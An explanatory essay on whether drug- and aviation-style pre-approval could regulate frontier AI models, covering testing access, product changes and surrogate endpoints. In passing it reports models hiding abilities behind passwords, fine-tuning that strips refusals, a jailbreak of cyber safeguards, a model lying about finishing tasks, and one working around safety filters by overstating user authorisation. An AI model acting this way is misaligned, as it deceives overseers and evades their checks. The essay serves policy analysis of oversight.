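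The first main gate comes before training, when the developer applies for permission with a description of the model, its training data and a timetable. The developer also predicts how well the model will perform at various points during training, and the regulator uses these predictions to set the security and safety measures it requires. If the model turns out much more capable than predicted, the regulator can demand stronger protection or pause the training. The developer therefore risks a delay if it underestimates the model, and may pay for unnecessary precautions if it overestimates it.

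Training takes several months, and the two sides use the time to agree on what the developer must prove. The FAA's lists of requirements for aircraft are very specific. For instance, emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The plan calls for an equally specific list for each AI model and a set of experiments to show that the model meets every item.

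The second main gate comes before deployment. The developer runs the experiments, and the regulator repeats some of them, ideally without saying beforehand which ones. The regulator has full access to the model, including the weights, and can run its own tests. If the model fails an item, the developer can supply more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a more limited release. The final certificate specifies how the developer may use the model and makes every other use illegal. Inspections and reports of harm continue after release, and the regulator can withdraw the certificate.

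The requirement for approval before training goes further than drug law, as does the licence that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would add another approval step by treating the publication of a model's weights separately from online access. That seems sensible, since a company can switch off an online service but cannot recall files that people have downloaded.

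The plan is frank about what might go wrong. It grades a dozen obstacles as "shallow", "blurry" or "deep", and a deep obstacle is one that approval cannot overcome without a lot more work. Five of them are deep:

- A developer might secretly use a model inside the company, or get one model approved and release another.
- Nobody knows how to write a list of requirements that covers every serious danger.
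- Nobody has tests reliable enough to show that a model meets each requirement.
- A threshold of computing power goes out of date.
- Approval might slow American companies enough to cost the country its lead.

According to projections cited in the plan, training a model with the capabilities that the threshold implied cost more than $150 million in 2024 and would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. If the regulator keeps the threshold where it is, efficient new models will fall below it with the same dangerous abilities. Lowering it to catch them could extend the rules to anyone with a few good chips. The plan suggests several tiers of scrutiny but still describes the problem as unsolved.

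The plan rates faked test results as "blurry", meaning that the evidence does not settle how serious the problem is. That rating is probably too mild. The plan also describes how Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and kept regulators confused until an employee disobeyed instructions and told them. Researchers have already made AI models that hide their abilities unless a user types a password, so it is easy to imagine a similar trick in AI testing.

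The aviation record is also less reassuring than the plan suggests. The plan reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, which leaves out two crashes abroad of the Boeing 737 MAX, a plane the FAA had certified after Boeing misled it. The plan's explanation is that Boeing had less to lose by annoying the regulator than a drug company would, because it depends less on a steady stream of new approvals.

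### The drug lag

The longest-running objection to approval is that people suffer while they wait for new drugs. Econlib, an online economics library, dates the phrase "drug lag" to soon after the 1962 amendments. The best-known figures are from University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman, who reported in 1973 that companies introduced an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and 16 a year in the decade after.

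Peltzman also estimated what the public had gained from the law. As Seidman explains, Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs, demand for those drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them. He compared the demand for new drugs soon after launch with the demand four years later, and found little difference even before 1962. He concluded that the law had saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but had also deprived them of $300–400 million a year in benefits from new drugs and information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. He therefore estimated that consumers were $250–350 million a year worse off, and wanted the amendments repealed.

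The pharmacologist William Wardell reached a similar conclusion by looking at particular drugs. He compared the United States with Britain from 1962 to 1971 and found that British patients had got useful medicines earlier, with little extra harm from side effects. He favoured keeping drug regulation but letting drugs onto the market sooner, watching them more closely afterwards and putting more controls on how doctors used them.

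One reply is that the law did not cause the whole decline. Grabowski and colleagues criticise Peltzman for predicting how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments and then blaming the law for the entire shortfall. Scientists might have been running out of easy discoveries. Even without the amendments, thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious, and better methods of detecting toxicity would have made testing more expensive. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain, though a major reason was that fewer American discoveries were arriving there.

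This reply lowers Peltzman's estimate but does not refute it. The economist Martin Baily tried to separate the effect of the law from that of a shortage of easy discoveries, and his model still implied that the amendments had more than tripled the cost of developing a new drug. When Grabowski and his colleagues added five more years of data, they could no longer detect an effect from the shortage.

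The FDA instead answered that the missing drugs were not important. This argument was weak, because most academic lists of important drugs also showed a decline, and new drugs' share of total sales fell from 20 per cent to 5.5 per cent in ten years. An FDA official told senators that he knew of no significant drug available abroad, without a good alternative in America, that was "known to be safe and effective", but the FDA itself decided what counted as known.

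### What approval prevented

Thalidomide is the obvious case in defence of approval regulation. It harmed thousands of babies abroad, while Seidman counts ten in the United States whose mothers had taken Merrell's experimental pills early in pregnancy. Frances Kelsey stopped the drug under the 1938 law, so the episode supports reviewing safety before sale and giving someone the power to refuse. It is not evidence against Peltzman, who was attacking the 1962 amendments. Those amendments did close the gap that let Merrell's pills out, by requiring companies to get the FDA's clearance before testing a drug on people.

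The review of older drugs, which found about a third of them ineffective, is better evidence for the 1962 law. Peltzman's figures suggest that fewer than a tenth of new drugs were ineffective. The two findings do not quite conflict, because he counted only new chemical compounds, while the review covered all the drugs that companies had brought out since 1938, including new mixtures of old ingredients. Seidman adds that drug companies made bolder claims and gave fewer warnings for the same drugs in Latin America, where the rules were looser.

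Hindsight also complicates the comparison with Britain. When senators demanded an example of a valuable drug that Americans could not get, Peltzman mentioned the heart drug practolol. Britain withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had damaged some patients' eyes. Practolol turned out to be a poor example, but its harms do not cancel the benefit of all the other drugs that arrived early.

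Some of the delay came from how the FDA was run, not from the law. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and its staff told Seidman that a single official, who distrusted the companies and thought there were enough drugs already, had been able to block them. Managers began removing such bottlenecks in 1970, and by 1974 Wardell was telling senators that the agency had improved markedly. *Peltzman Revisited* credits the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits, which shows how much a few months can matter. The vaccines still went through large trials, so the case also shows that an agency can move quickly without giving up its veto.

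The incentives of the people who decide are harder to change. An FDA commissioner complained that Congress had held countless hearings about drugs the agency should not have approved, and not one about a drug it had failed to approve. The victims of a bad drug can testify, but people whom an unapproved drug would have saved usually do not know that it would have saved them. In the model above, officials who get no credit for benefits act as though B were close to zero, so almost no amount of evidence is enough for approval. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure.

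### Delay and AI models

Daniel Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, responded to White House adviser Kevin Hassett's comparison with drug trials. Castro argued that developers release new models every few months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He also thought AI models were closer to speech than to medicines, and American law rarely lets the government license speech in advance.

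Five to nine years is an unrealistic forecast for AI. Drug trials are slow largely because researchers may have to wait years for a disease to return or a side effect to appear, and most tests of AI models need no such wait. *Certified Safe* proposes saving more time by planning the tests during training and having the regulator check results as they come in. But the objection also applies to shorter delays. The FDA's final review of a drug takes six to ten months after the trials end, and a model that waited that long might be out of date by its release.

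While a regulator reviews a drug, a patient whose only hope is that drug has no alternative. Someone waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the previous one, so the loss is the difference between the two. That difference may be trivial for writing emails, but it could be large if the new model is much better at diagnosing illness or finding security flaws. Nobody has estimated this loss for AI, as Peltzman attempted to do for drugs.

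Castro makes two other objections that a faster regulator would not resolve. The first is that other countries would keep building advanced models, and people could download the ones with published weights. Carpenter and Ezell accept that approval in one country would have limited effect without international cooperation, but they offer one hopeful precedent. Europe used to have looser drug rules than the United States, and it tightened them instead of competing to have the loosest. However, model files are much harder to stop at a border than drugs.

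Castro's second, political objection is that a government able to block a company's products can use that power in a quarrel with the company. He asks how the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War would have gone if officials could have blocked all of Anthropic's new models. The FDA seeks advice from committees of outside experts, which makes it harder for one person to decide for bad reasons. An AI regulator could do the same, though it would have to find enough experts who do not work for AI companies.

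Castro would rather give more money to CAISI, the American testing centre, and keep its work with companies voluntary. He says the major developers have generally not objected to government testing. That is a fair point in favour of voluntary tests, but the tests companies have agreed to so far could not stop a release.

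## What the tested product is when a model keeps changing

A tablet from a pharmacy contains the same molecule that volunteers took in Phase III, so the trial results apply to it. AI products are less stable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an update on 6 August 2026 that gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of Codex, the company's coding tool, stayed on the July version. Two models were then in use under the same name. METR (2026) had published its outside evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol about six weeks before the update.

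A regulator that licensed "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have to decide what the licence covered. The weights are the easiest part to identify, because they are a file and anyone with two copies can check whether they are identical. But the product people use also includes written instructions, tools, safeguards and a certain amount of computing for each answer, and the company can change any of these after a test.

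### Which test results survive a change

Fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training, changes a model's weights. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with almost any harmful request. So a test of what the original model refuses to do is weak evidence of what a fine-tuned version will refuse, unless the test is repeated on that version. Results about a model's knowledge are more likely to stay accurate, since ten examples teach it very little biology, but fine-tuning can still make the model better at using the knowledge it already has.

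The instructions are mostly a "system prompt", text that a company places before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions on the company's website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that reaches the model through the programming interface can write different instructions, so it shouldn't rely on the website's scores. Anthropic also found that the model was more likely than its recent predecessors to assert a falsehood when instructed to, if the falsehood seemed fairly harmless. New instructions can therefore invalidate a test result about honesty or refusals, though they usually have less effect on results about ability.

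A model's abilities depend much more on its tools and the software that connects them to it, often called scaffolding. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that he considered just as good at the task if the user built more scaffolding around it. Better tools won't overturn a finding that a model can break into a network, but a finding that it can't applies only to the tools it had during the test.

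Many safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, which is for the public, blocks more requests about biology and cybersecurity than Mythos, which is for vetted users. A test of the information about viruses stored in the weights therefore applies to both products, but whether a stranger can get at that information has to be tested on each product separately.

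Safeguards can also make it unclear which model a tester is testing. In the previous release, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters sent some suspicious prompts to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. Fable 5's safeguards also changed after release. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model in June 2026 because of a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and lifted the restrictions after the problem was addressed.

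The same model can score differently when it uses more computing per answer, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing. On a set of biochemistry questions, Pro scored 39 per cent and the ordinary version 32 per cent. On questions about practical laboratory work, Pro scored just under 82 per cent, experts scored 80 per cent, and the ordinary version scored below the experts. OpenAI generally treats safety results for the ordinary version as good evidence about Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter.

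A drug's label specifies a dose, but ChatGPT's paying users can use a slider to set how much effort GPT-5.6 Sol puts into an answer. Fortune (2026) noted that when OpenAI published results for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, it gave the highest score across all effort settings. That score is appropriate for a test of danger, because an attacker would choose the best setting, but it overstates the performance an ordinary user gets.

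All this suggests first testing the weights without safeguards but with good tools and plenty of computing power, then testing each product built on them. Anthropic does roughly this, using Mythos 5.1 to measure what the model can do and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public will encounter. Even so, it is hard to keep track of which version was tested. According to one passage in Anthropic's card, all the evaluations in the section on catastrophic risks used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. But according to a later passage in that section, several biology scores came from an earlier snapshot without safeguards, because later ones refused too many questions.

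### Testing one version and releasing another

The American and British institutes jointly tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which the company released on 5 December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The early version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release and had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted their prompts and software to work around these faults, ran the tests, fixed more problems and repeated the tests. On 40 hacking exercises, the American testers found that o1 solved 45 per cent when given ten attempts at each, compared with 35 per cent for the best older model they tried.

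The institutes warned that a version better at using tools might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions. They said they had a "limited period of access" to the model but did not say how many days.

According to *Scope of testing*, an online copy of part of OpenAI's report on o1, the company kept training the model between a near-final version and the release, which made it better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI considered these changes incremental and decided that its earlier tests of dangerous capabilities still applied. It may well have been right, but formatting was one of the faults that the institutes had struggled with, so the change could plausibly have raised the scores they measured too. For a drug, the FDA would have a say in whether the old results still counted.

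The GPT-5.5 card describes a similar case in 2026. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. OpenAI published the card two weeks later. SecureBio found that the later version beat every human expert score on its tests of biological knowledge, but it did not systematically examine whether users could get around the safeguards. The versions it tested "differ slightly from the deployed model", and SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on the released one.

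Britain's institute tested GPT-5.5's defences against misuse for cyberattacks. After six hours of expert work, it found a single technique that got the model to help with every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked every verified serious attack from its separate campaigns with outside experts. That is good evidence that they stop attacks people had already found, but weaker evidence that they would stop new ones.

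OpenAI was right to change the product after this test, because a rule against changing the tested version would have released a known flaw to the public. But there was no second test that worked.

### How long testers get

Testers often have little time for a first test, let alone a second. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects published figures on testing time. Miclchen used Claude for the research and checked some of the results by hand. Many companies do not publish a figure, so the ones collected may not be typical.

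| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

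Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 come closest to that. Apollo Research, which had early access to Claude Opus 4.6, declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to develop would have taken too long.

More testing time would not be enough if testers could only type questions and read the answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access. The lightest lets testers only question the model and gives them little background information, which might suit a minor update. The fullest lets them examine the model's internal workings and fine-tune it, which might suit a large jump in capability or a release decision that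 depends on the results. Under approval regulation, that decision always depends on the results, so under this scheme an AI regulator would usually have a claim to the fullest access, which outside testers rarely get now.

METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was better than most. OpenAI provided the final version, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's unedited written reasoning. However, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's published account.

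Because access is voluntary, companies can also withhold it. Britain's institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, although it had tested GPT-6 Astra days before. A later test can still find problems, but as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out, the institute misses the period before launch when a company can still change the safeguards.

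### Open weights, added tools, near-copies and internal use

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls any part of the product. Anyone can fine-tune away the refusals, leave out the filters, add tools and spend as much on computing as they like. Tests of the safeguards are then close to worthless, and the regulator has to estimate what the most dangerous modified version could do. Even a careful estimate goes out of date as people invent better scaffolding. Carpenter and Ezell mention research on models that resist harmful modification, but consider it unclear how much this will help.

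A bank or hospital may connect somebody else's model to its own records and let it act on them. The developer tested the model without those connections, and the bank or hospital often lacks the information to test the combination. The AI Now Institute's experts thought developers should at least have to document their base models, including the training data, so that others could evaluate applications built on them.

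A supplier can give the FDA confidential manufacturing details in a drug master file, and a drug company can refer to that file in its own application without seeing it. An AI developer could likewise file its test results and technical details with a regulator, and a bank building on the developer's model would have to test only what it had added. This seems to be one of the easier parts of drug law to copy.

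Near-copies are harder to classify. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a new model with almost the same design and data as an approved one might not count as a new product. They add that the boundary also matters after release, because a regulator can pool reports of harm only if the products are sufficiently alike.

Models that seem similar can behave differently. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of trials, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4, although its rates of deceptive action were otherwise low and similar to those of earlier models. A regulator that approved GPT-5.5 because it resembled GPT-5.4 could have missed this increase.

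A model can pose risks while it is used only inside the company that made it, so a licence required only for sale would come too late. OpenAI's staff used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 before release, and Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. This is a little like the FDA's review before a drug's first human trial, except that OpenAI decides whether to approve its own model.

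### What drug and device law does about change

Drug makers change their products after approval, for example by moving production to a new factory or altering an inactive ingredient. The FDA sorts these changes by how much they could affect the drug's quality, and therefore its safety and effectiveness. For a major change, the firm files a supplement to its application and waits for approval. For a moderate change, the firm notifies the FDA and can start selling the changed product after 30 days, or sometimes immediately. The firm lists minor changes in an annual report.

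AI companies could use similar categories, but someone would have to know in advance which changes were minor. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Computation is easy to measure, but Qi's ten examples would fall far below any such threshold. The effect of a change is a better guide than its size, so a regulator could require the same short set of tests on every new version, and a full review if the results changed much.

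The rules for generic drugs are a poor fit for AI models that keep changing. A generic's maker does not have to repeat the original trials if it shows that its drug contains the same active ingredient and reaches the blood at about the same rate and to about the same extent. Usually, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two products on these measures must lie between 80 and 125 per cent. This works because the same molecule at the same level in the blood should have the same effects. There is no known comparable measurement that would guarantee two AI models behave similarly. The original model's capability results could apply to an exact copy of its weights, but a near-copy would need its own tests.

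American law is less strict about similarity for medical devices than for drugs. Many devices reach the market because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, even if they are not identical. Small differences can add up over successive devices until the latest is very different from the one originally tested. If AI models were approved this way, they would drift much faster, because companies replace them every few months.

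The most promising precedent is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into device law in 2022. A company that makes a program for reading scans can use its original application to describe future changes, how it will make and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, it might retrain the program on images from a new scanner if accuracy stays above an agreed level.

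A whole frontier model would be difficult to fit into such a plan because it has no single intended use and no single accuracy figure to protect. Safeguards fit better. A developer could get advance permission to close a newly discovered loophole immediately, on condition that it reran an agreed set of attacks, checked that the fix did not block too many legitimate requests, and gave outside testers a working copy within a few days. For GPT-5.5, that last condition would have required OpenAI to correct the configuration fault and let Britain's institute try again.

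## Endpoints: what a test of an AI model would have to measure

A frontier model has no single accuracy figure, so a regulator deciding whether to approve one would first have to choose an endpoint, the outcome that determines whether the model passes.

### Choosing the outcome before the trial

The FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), guidance written for American, European and Japanese regulators, tells firms to choose one main outcome, or primary endpoint, for most trials and define it exactly before the trial begins. Even "death" is too vague, because researchers could count how many patients are alive after a year or compare how long the patients in each group lived. A drug that delays death by a few months might pass one test and fail the other. A firm can almost never change the primary endpoint once it knows which patients got the drug.

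This strictness guards against lucky results. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to work on any one outcome. If a firm measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. An AI developer that runs 20 tests and advertises the best result can benefit from luck in the same way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites evidence that selective reporting by commercial developers distorted Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models.

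Researchers also have to measure the outcome consistently. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) requires "well-defined and reliable" methods of assessing patients, and says the FDA will not consider isolated case reports as evidence that a drug works. By that standard, an impressive demonstration of a chatbot solving one problem would not count as evidence.

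AI developers could meet both requirements by fixing a list of questions in advance and scoring the answers the same way every time. They have much more trouble with a third requirement, that the endpoint reflect something important to the people affected, because answers on a test don't themselves help or harm anyone.

### From a score to a harm

Britain's AI Safety Institute wrote in 2024 that its evaluations focus on what models can do, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the same aim. Whether a capability leads to harm depends on what people do with it. In drug terms, a capability score is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about because they can observe it sooner or more cheaply.

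Drug regulators often rely on surrogate endpoints. A firm can win approval for a blood pressure drug by showing that it lowers blood pressure, without waiting years to count strokes. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency approved 45 per cent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate. This gives AI testers a precedent for measuring something other than harm, but they know little about how their measurements relate to harm.

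For example, a test might ask a chatbot questions about viruses because people fear that somebody will use it to start an epidemic. At least five things have to be true before a high score leads to deaths.

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Score to ability | A model that answers the questions can also help with real laboratory work | Weak, because few tests use complete real tasks |
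| Ability to access | A malicious user can get past the safeguards | Good for the attacks testers have tried, missing for the rest |
| Access to uplift | The model makes the user more likely to succeed than existing tools would | Some, from studies that use harmless stand-in tasks |
| Uplift to attempt | Somebody with the materials and the wish to do it tries | Missing |
| Attempt to harm | The attempt works and health authorities fail to contain it | Missing for attempts that use AI |

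The uncertainties multiply, so if experts knew the probability at each of the five links only to within a factor of three, their estimate for the whole chain could be wrong by a factor of 243. The problem is somewhat smaller for cyberattacks, because companies notice many real break-ins and can count them.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that question sets and red-teaming do not capture how a model's capability combines with a person's intentions. It recommends measuring uplift directly and calls for theories that link the stand-in tasks in uplift studies to real threats. This call suggests that little is yet known about what happens after a person succeeds at a stand-in task.

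### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The standard warning about surrogates comes from a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats, which came early and out of rhythm, were unusually likely to die suddenly. Existing drugs suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed obvious that they would also prevent sudden deaths.

In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), the physician Mike Lauer recalls that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions based on this reasoning. When a few sceptics proposed a trial to test it, many colleagues thought the trial would be unethical because they believed the drugs clearly worked.

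The trial the sceptics wanted enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so everyone who took a drug in the main trial had already improved on the surrogate.

For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, the trial compared 755 patients on a drug with 743 on a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months as 63 deaths in the drug group (8.3 per cent) and 26 in the placebo group (3.5 per cent). That is about 37 more deaths than expected if the drugs had no effect. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the drug group's risk at 1.6 to 4.5 times the placebo group's (95 per cent confidence interval), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

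| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The researchers stopped giving patients these two drugs in 1989 and continued with a third, moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it. The researchers stopped that trial early too.

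The researchers never found out how encainide and flecainide killed people. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting, were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups, so a doctor watching for milder side effects would have had no warning. A death would not have seemed strange either, because these patients already had heart disease. Post-market surveillance depends on somebody noticing that a harm is unusual and reporting it, but in this case researchers could detect the harm only by comparing the two groups.

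### What it takes to trust a surrogate

The doctors were right that frequent extra beats predicted sudden death. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) uses the trial to explain that a measure can be good at identifying which patients will die and still be useless for judging a drug, because the drug may also affect the body in ways the measure does not pick up.

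In its guidance, the FDA therefore looks for three kinds of evidence: a biological reason to expect the surrogate and the outcome to be connected, studies of patients in which the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials showing that treatments which change the surrogate also change the outcome. The heart drugs had the first two. For the third, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group generally wants several randomised trials.

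The FDA calls a surrogate "validated" once it has all this evidence. One with a strong rationale but too little trial data may be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and can support faster approval of drugs for serious diseases. A measure still under study is a "candidate".

Statisticians have tried to define a valid surrogate more formally. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* summarises conditions that Prentice proposed in 1989. One is that the surrogate should have the same relation to the outcome whichever treatment a patient gets. The heart drugs broke this condition, since a low number of extra beats was a much worse sign in patients whose number had been lowered by a drug. The biostatistician DeMets, in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, adds that a surrogate must capture all of a treatment's effects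 on the outcome. This is a demanding requirement, and the Prentice conditions have been of limited practical use.

Relying on surrogate endpoints still causes problems for regulators. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. According to IFP, an American think tank, several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow patients' decline, and three of the agency's outside advisers resigned.

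Medicine uses surrogates for harm as well as for benefit, and the surrogates for harm are closer to most AI safety tests. For example, if a drug lengthens the QT interval on a heart tracing, doctors take it as a sign that the drug may cause a dangerous heart rhythm. They could learn this only because some patients had developed that rhythm. AI testers have no such record for the worst harms, and they could get one only if those harms occurred.

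### Do AI scores measure what their names suggest?

In AI, even the link between a test score and an ability is uncertain. Researchers use a term from psychology, "construct validity", for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks for AI models. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

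Most papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, especially for ideas such as "harmlessness". The choice of questions can also mislead. For example, problems reused from a mathematics exam that bans calculators will have numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a good score won't show how well the model handles harder numbers.

The review covered academic papers up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about the confidential tests that safety institutes run. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, but the figures are low enough that some disagreement hardly matters.

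Kearns examined a possible remedy, combining many flawed benchmarks to estimate the ability behind them, much as psychologists infer a personality trait from many survey answers. Existing versions of this method tended to produce a number that mostly reflected a model's size, which a regulator can learn without testing the model. Kearns built a statistical model that treats size as one influence on ability and allows for errors in the scores. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method based on size and past scores. This is progress on the link between scores and ability, but it doesn't address the links between ability and harm.

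Company safety thresholds are supposed to connect a model's capabilities to severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definitions. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and the "Critical" threshold if they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI tracks a category of capability only if it can identify a plausible way the capability could lead to severe harm.

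A threshold that rests only on a plausible route, the first of medicine's three kinds of evidence, would be a candidate surrogate on the FDA's scale. An internal OpenAI group approves the reasoning behind the thresholds, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company 25 per cent for outside validation of that reasoning. The word "significantly" is also open to wide interpretation. A drug-style endpoint would give a figure, for instance that the model must not raise the share of novices who complete a certain laboratory task from 10 per cent to more than 15 per cent.

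### How to validate an AI surrogate

For common harms, a developer could follow medicine's example fairly closely. To study harm from bad medical advice, for example, the developer would score several models on a medical safety test before release and then count how often each model's users came to harm. If the scores predicted the harm, the developer could randomly give some users an update that improved the score and check whether they were hurt less often than other users. Software companies often test updates this way, but tracking users' health would be slow and raise privacy problems.

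This approach can't work for an AI-assisted epidemic, because there are no outcomes to count. Researchers could still validate part of the chain from test score to epidemic by checking whether a model's score on virus questions predicts how much it helps people work with a harmless organism in a supervised laboratory. For the rest, they would have to rely on expert judgment about how many people might attempt an attack and how likely they would be to succeed, so the test would remain a candidate surrogate however carefully they designed it.

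The arrhythmia trial suggests that a score may be a good guide to danger until a developer sets out to lower it. If the developer trains a model to refuse questions that look like the test, the score will fall, but an attacker who words the request differently may get as much help as before. A regulator would therefore need evidence that each method of lowering the score also lowers the danger. The FDA guidance similarly warns that a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another that acts on the same disease in a different way.

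### How much a clean record proves

Testers could avoid surrogates and look for the failure itself, such as a model giving dangerous instructions. If they never see the failure, a simple calculation shows how much they can learn from its absence.

If a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

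p ≈ 3 / n.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

The same calculation gives Tutt's figure for self-driving cars, since 3 divided by 265 million miles is about 1.13 per 100 million miles. A single failure in 3,000 tests would weaken the bound, and the testers could then rule out only rates above about 1 in 630. If the developer fixes the fault, the product has changed, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

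Drug trials have the same limitation, but regulators can accept it because the drug has shown a benefit, a side effect harms one patient at a time, and doctors can report cases later. These reasons offer little reassurance if a single failure of an AI model could harm thousands of people.

AI testers have one big advantage, because 30 million prompts are far easier to arrange than 30 million patients. Creating 30 million independent tests is harder. Thirty million rewordings of a thousand questions mostly test the same thousand things, and Bean and colleagues found that nearly half of the benchmarks they reviewed used synthetic examples to add more items. Another program would also have to grade most of the answers, and if it could not detect some kind of failure, more tests would not reveal it.

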